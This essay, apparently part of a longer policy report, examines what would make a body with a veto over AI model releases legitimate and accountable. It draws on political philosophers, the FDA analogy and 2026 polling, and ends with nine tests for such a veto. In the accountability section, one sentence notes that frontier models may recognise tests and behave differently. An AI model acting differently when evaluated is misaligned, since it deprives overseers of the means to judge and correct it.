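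A dangerous medicine mostly injures the people who take it, and a patient with pancreatic cancer can choose to accept the risk. But a model that helped somebody make a biological weapon would injure people who had never used it, which weakens the case for letting desperate or adventurous customers decide for themselves. A country that waits also loses the protection Americans had from thalidomide, because a model released elsewhere may still harm it.

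Responsibility is also more divided for an AI model than for a drug. A drug company applies for approval of a finished product and is responsible for what is in it. An AI model may be trained by one company, adapted by another and built into a product by a third, and the danger may appear only when their work is combined.

AI is easier to regulate than medicine in one respect. Seidman complained that drug approval was nearly all or nothing, since doctors could prescribe an approved drug largely as they liked. Wardell wanted drugs released earlier and monitored closely. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can do this well by starting with a few customers, watching for misuse and switching the model off if necessary.

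Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and improve their tests before copying the FDA. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval regulation, but it also lists preparations a government should pursue before applying it to frontier models. The FDA developed in stages. Congress gave it power over unsafe drugs in 1938 and didn't require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. By then its staff had reviewed thousands of applications.

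## What makes a body with a veto legitimate and accountable

Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because Congress had given her agency, the FDA, that power. A university pharmacologist who reached the same conclusion could have published it but could not have stopped a sale. Like the pharmacologist, AI safety advocates have no authority over companies, even if they are right about the danger. Somebody else has to give them that authority, and people who think they are wrong need a reason to accept it.

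### Expertise and authority

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, says that people who infer authority from expertise commit the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks in a 2006 Cato Unbound essay, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) points out that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

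Estlund argues that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, leaving out only those that are crazy or vicious. Even if Catholics are right about God's will, they have no right to rule atheists, because a reasonable atheist can doubt that Catholics know it. Estlund objects to giving economists or graduates extra votes for the same reason. A reasonable citizen could suspect that educated people share some bias nobody has thought to check for, even if they don't.

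AI safety researchers know more about AI than most people do, but many of them also share an ethical outlook, get funding from the same few donors and belong to the same social circles. Someone could reasonably worry that this background leads them to overrate distant catastrophes. Under Estlund's test, that worry counts against giving them power even if it is mistaken.

Estlund thinks a procedure must also do better than chance at reaching good decisions, in a way that all reasonable people can recognise. Tossing a coin would give everyone an equal chance of getting their way, but nobody would accept laws made like that. His model is the jury trial, which is reliable enough when properly run that a jailer should not free a prisoner he privately thinks is innocent. Likewise, a company might have a duty to obey a mistaken refusal if it came from a procedure that usually weighs the evidence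 well, but it would have no duty to obey a group of researchers merely because they happened to be right.

The best reply to Estlund's objection is that it sets too strict a test by requiring authority to be acceptable to all reasonable people. Mulligan argues in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that the objection would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system. Some reasonable people do doubt that majorities decide well. If Mulligan is right, an AI regulator shouldn't have to be acceptable to everyone, but it still doesn't follow that those who know best should decide.

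### Brennan's case for giving the competent a veto

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) also begins with juries. Brennan argues that nobody should go to prison because the jurors ignored the evidence, believed a conspiracy theory or hated the defendant's religion. He concludes that it is unjust to take away someone's liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He applies this "competence principle" to voters too. He concedes that restricting the vote would fail a test like Estlund's, but thinks it would be less unjust than letting incompetent people rule.

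He later proposed a milder version in which everyone keeps the vote but an "epistocratic council" can veto any law. Citizens would join the council by passing a demanding exam, and the public could vote on what the exam should cover, as Vandamme explains in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (2019).

Brennan also answers Estlund directly, writing in a 2011 comment on the economics site Econlib that denying power to incompetent people isn't the same as claiming that experts should rule. A veto fits this answer well, since its holder can block a bad decision but can't make a new one.

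Brennan's council would use its veto to stop the state from imposing a law on people, whereas an authority with a veto over AI models would itself be the state imposing a decision on a company and its customers. The competence principle therefore applies to the authority and counts against any order that officials issue without properly examining the evidence.

It also provides a good argument for having a veto. Brennan defends the principle partly because he thinks it is wrong to expose people to undue risk without their agreement. A company that carelessly releases a dangerous model exposes people who have never used it to that kind of risk. They have a strong claim to have competent people check the company, though this doesn't settle which competent people should do it.

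Vandamme replies to Brennan that good decisions require impartiality as well as knowledge. An exam can identify people who know which policies work, but it can't stop them from favouring people like themselves once they hold power. Having to answer to the whole population helps prevent this, though imperfectly. Vandamme's objection is particularly strong for AI, because the best evaluator may be able to estimate a model's risk but has no special standing to say how many delayed medical treatments a lower risk is worth.

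Choosing the experts is also a problem. *Authority and Expertise*, an article in political philosophy, argues that an expert's authority is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't leave people with much the same difficulty the expert was supposed to solve. A senator who can't tell whether a model is dangerous may be no better at telling which AI researcher to believe, especially when winners of the field's highest prize disagree. The politicians who control the selection may also pick their own supporters. Gibbons argues in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* that critics exaggerate this danger, but any president who appointed an AI regulator would be tempted to do the same.

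### Whether the field can speak for humanity

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, made a related complaint about their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Cremer and Kemp argued that the most influential way of studying them, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", mixes the question of how humanity might die out with an ethical vision in which humanity should develop its technology as far as possible and fill the future with enormous numbers of people. On that view, a peaceful world that stopped advancing might count as an existential catastrophe.

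Most people have never heard of this vision, and many would reject it. Cremer and Kemp thought that a field so small and unrepresentative should not define the danger for everyone. They also feared that people who believe everything is at stake will accept dangerous remedies, such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future is best, borrow methods from established risk assessment, recruit more widely, and submit their policy recommendations to democratic debate.

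The criticism is weaker against the claim that AI is dangerous. People don't need a theory about the far future to object to a technology that might kill them, and the coalition asking for regulation now includes consumer groups and allies of President Trump. The criticism is much stronger when officials must decide how much to give up for safety. Matthew Barnett's calculation about a one-year pause included only people alive now. Someone who gives equal weight to trillions of possible future people would accept the same pause for a far smaller cut in the risk of catastrophe. Two honest regulators could agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions, so a legislature should settle as much of this trade-off as it can before any regulator takes office.

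### Why democracies delegate to people nobody elected

Democracies already let unelected officials set interest rates and approve drugs. Vandamme treats bodies like these as borderline cases because voters don't choose them, but they answer to elected politicians. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave two main reasons for creating them: they provide expertise, and politicians find it hard to keep long-term promises. A finance minister who has promised low inflation will want an economic boom just before an election. Letting an independent central bank set interest rates makes the promise believable.

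AI policy has the same problem. A government might promise to block dangerous models, then relent when a rival country releases one or a company offers to build a large factory in a marginal seat. It might also promise not to punish companies for their politics. An independent body makes both promises more credible, provided that a president can't dismiss its members for making inconvenient decisions.

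Majone thought, however, that independent agencies should handle only problems whose solution benefits more or less everyone, and that elected politicians should decide who gains at whose expense. By that standard, an agency should be able to stop a model that would help people build biological weapons, but politicians should decide how many jobs AI may replace. A limit on how fast AI may improve, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, is harder to assign because it reduces a danger that everyone shares but also protects some workers and makes some patients wait longer for treatment.

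The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from participation that makes decisions reflect what people want, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve people's problems. Central banks rely heavily on output legitimacy, and anyone can check their results against the monthly inflation figures.

An AI regulator couldn't earn legitimacy through results as easily as a central bank can. If it works, the public sees a delayed product and no disaster, which is also what people would see if the product had been harmless. It could go years without a result that would persuade a sceptic, so it will depend more on participation and fair procedure than a central bank does.

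Even visibly good results may not be enough to make a body legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a slightly different sense, to mean whether people believe that power is rightful. He points out that social media gave people far more opportunity to publish and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of companies should make the rules. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions like a court. Abiri thinks such procedures can improve how a company makes decisions but can't justify its authority to make them.

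OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they would fund themselves, to coordinate testing before release and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, but Austin notes that no public agency would supervise it as the SEC supervises FINRA. The new body might do excellent work, but it would have only the powers its members chose to give it.

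### Having to explain, and being open to challenge

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard definition of accountability in 2007. Someone is accountable to a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an electorate, if they must explain and justify their conduct to it, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. All these parts are necessary, so an official who publishes a report that nobody can question is transparent but not accountable, and an official who answers questions but can't face consequences isn't accountable either.

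*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Bovens's conditions to rate six ways of governing AI, and rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices highest. However, its evidence is largely about how manufacturers answer to the FDA, which can recall their products. A regulator can hold companies to account without being accountable itself, so this evidence doesn't establish whether the FDA answers to anyone, which is the more important question for a body with a veto.

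Rost also argues that oversight works only if the overseers can judge for themselves what they are overseeing. Forcing disclosure helps when the obstacle is a trade secret, but helps less when a frontier model recognises a test and behaves differently. These are one analyst's ratings, which Rost presents as hypotheses, but the same reasoning applies to oversight of the regulator itself. A congressional committee can't hold an AI regulator to account if it has to ask the regulator what the evidence means. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding the office in 1995.

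The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explains why even good officials need such checks. His *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as not living under anyone's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. By this standard, even a wise and well-meaning regulator dominates a company if nobody can challenge its decisions. Vouching for the character of safety advocates therefore doesn't answer the objection that their power would be unchecked.

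Pettit requires that people be able to contest decisions effectively, but he doesn't require a vote on every one. He favours independent commissions for some matters that politicians would distort. To contest a decision effectively, people need grounds for objecting, a channel for the objection, and a forum that will hear it impartially. For an AI veto, these would be published reasons, a right of appeal, and an independent court or tribunal.

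People who fear a model the regulator has approved also need a way to object, and courts seldom give them one. Many American states have an office that challenges electricity prices on behalf of customers. A similar public advocate for AI could appeal approvals. This would also give safety campaigners a useful role arguing for caution, while leaving the decision to somebody else.

A regulator can reduce the number of disputes by offering choices. Anne Jeffrey, who defends a limited form of rule by expert institutions, suggests limiting these institutions to directives that leave people several workable options. An AI authority that would otherwise refuse a model could let the company choose between releasing it only to vetted customers and releasing it more widely without the dangerous ability.

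### Secrecy, speed and irreversible harm

Supporters of a strong veto can argue that these checks suit ordinary regulation but not AI, because the evidence may be too dangerous to publish, the threat may arrive within hours, and a mistake may be permanent. Each reason justifies relaxing a different check rather than all of them.

If researchers find a way to make a model write cyberweapons, officials would have a reason to keep the method from the public, because publishing it would help criminals. But officials could still show the method to the company, a judge with a security clearance and a few members of Congress, and tell everyone else what kind of danger they had found.

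Closed hearings can let errors go unchallenged. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Nobody before the judges had a reason to look for mistakes. A secret hearing about an AI model should therefore include the company's lawyers, or at least an independent lawyer arguing against the order.

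The need to act quickly is a reason to review an order after it takes effect instead of before. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration can immediately suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency. The holder can ask the separate National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. Nobody outside the department reviewed the order against Claude Fable 5 before it was lifted, but it could have gone through a similar five-day review while the model stayed offline.

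The argument from irreversible harm is the most serious. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a company can release a blocked model next month. That is a good reason to block first when officials are unsure. But refusals can also do permanent damage. A patient may die waiting for a treatment, and a small company may go bankrupt. A brief halt is easy to undo, a year's halt is much harder to undo, and an order to delete a model can't be undone. Officials should need more evidence the longer an order lasts, partly because they have had more time to gather it.

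An expiry date enforces this only if somebody other than the official has to agree to an extension. American presidents can renew their own declarations of national emergency every year, and they have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The Center for AI Policy's licensing bill included sweeping emergency powers, but it was better designed in this respect because it required Congress to approve any extension.

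### What the public has agreed to

Advocates often say that the public is on their side, and polls support them on the broad question of whether AI needs more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said at about the right pace.

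Two polls from June covered more specific policies. The AI Policy Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). A week after Fable 5 went offline, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
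| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety and security standards, or the same ban? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Verasight | Should the federal government have authority to block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk"? | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
| Verasight | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
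| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
| Navigator Research | Which three of these do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none 17% |

Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure, but together they suggest that most voters want rules and would accept a ban only if the alternative were no regulation.

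Verasight's 81% is the most direct evidence of support for a veto, but the question's wording strongly encouraged that answer. It assumed that somebody had already found a risk, without saying who or how large the risk was, and gave respondents no way to say they were unsure. When Verasight asked who should win an actual dispute, support for the government dropped to 49%. The drop is partly due to the "not sure" option, and probably also because people like the idea of blocking dangerous models more than they like the people who would do it.

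Gallup also found that 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety, but only 54% thought the government should write them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans while a Republican was president, which suggests that many people judge a regulator partly by who is in charge of it.

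The preference for independent experts may not extend to safety organisations. Navigator Research defined these experts as people outside both government and the AI industry, which would cover METR and most campaign groups, but respondents may have been picturing a professor with no stake in the matter. About half left independent experts out even though they could choose three options. None of these questions covered whether someone who had campaigned for a veto should help to use it.

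A poll can't establish that the public consents to safety advocates holding a veto. Someone can support speed limits without agreeing that the people who campaigned for them should have the power to stop cars. In a democracy, citizens consent to particular officials by electing them, or by electing the people who appoint and can dismiss them. A legislature can learn from polls that the public wants a veto, but it then has to choose who holds it and take the blame if the choice is bad.

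### Nine tests for a veto

These arguments lead to a list of tests that anyone could apply to a bill, an agency or a private auditor:

1. **Elected authority.** An elected legislature gave the body its power and can take it back.
2. **A narrow mandate.** The law lists the dangers that justify a refusal and what officials must show.
3. **Mixed appointments.** Several elected officials choose the members, and no single professional or social circle has a majority.
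4. **Disclosed interests.** Members and testers declare their investments, recent employers, funders and past campaigning.
5. **Published reasons.** The body explains approvals as well as refusals, and shows any secret evidence to an independent reviewer.
6. **Appeal.** A company can challenge a refusal before someone independent, who must decide by a deadline, and a public advocate can challenge an approval.
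7. **Removal.** Someone elected can dismiss a member for neglect or abuse, but must give the reason in public.
8. **Expiry.** Emergency orders lapse within days or weeks unless another body confirms them, and the power itself lapses unless the legislature renews it.
9. **Answerability for both errors.** The body reports the harm done by models it approved and the benefits lost from those it blocked or delayed.

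The case for mixed appointments is partly mathematical. Suppose each member of a seven-person panel judges difficult models correctly 70% of the time. If the members make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 87% of the time. If they all learned from the same people and make the same mistakes, the panel will be right 70% of the time, no better than one member alone. This applies the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Estlund doubts that the theorem can justify democracy, but a legislature can design a small panel to encourage independent judgment. The members still have to be competent, because adding people who are wrong more often than right makes the panel worse, even if it looks balanced.

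How much each test matters depends on how broad the veto is. If a law forbids only models that can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the mandate and the right of appeal matter most. A judge can compare the evidence with the law and overturn a bad refusal, whoever made it, so the members' opinions about the far future will seldom affect the outcome.

If the body can instead block any "unacceptable" risk or limit how fast the whole industry advances, a judge has little to compare its decisions with, and courts are reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions. Published reasons are still useful, but a clever official can write plausible reasons for almost anything. A broad veto therefore has to rely mainly on elected authority, which makes politicians responsible for creating the power; mixed appointments, which keep one group's outlook from deciding everything;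 and expiry, which makes the legislature review what the body has done.

The rules for removing members also matter, but they can easily go wrong. If the president can dismiss members at will, the president effectively holds the veto, and Majone's reason for having an independent body no longer applies. If nobody can dismiss them, they may become the unaccountable group that critics fear. An expiry date is a safer protection against a bad regulator, because it lets Congress end the whole arrangement without giving anyone control over individual decisions.

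The United States has used an expiring law to limit a different kind of power. After Watergate, Congress created independent counsels, prosecutors who could investigate senior officials and whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. They had great discretion and almost unlimited budgets, but the law expired every five years unless Congress renewed it. Republicans came to hate the law during the Iran-Contra investigation, and Democrats during the investigation of President Clinton. In 1999 both parties let it lapse. Because it expired on its own, they didn't have to assemble a majority to repeal it or prove that any prosecutor had broken the rules, which would have been difficult.

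If the law had an expiry date, companies would lobby hard before each renewal, and it might lapse just when a dangerous model was about to appear. Congress could limit the damage by making the narrow power to stop weapons-related models permanent and putting the expiry date only on the broader power. The ninth test would then supply much of the evidence for the renewal debate, including evidence of the harm done by refusals, which Congress used to overlook in its hearings on the FDA.
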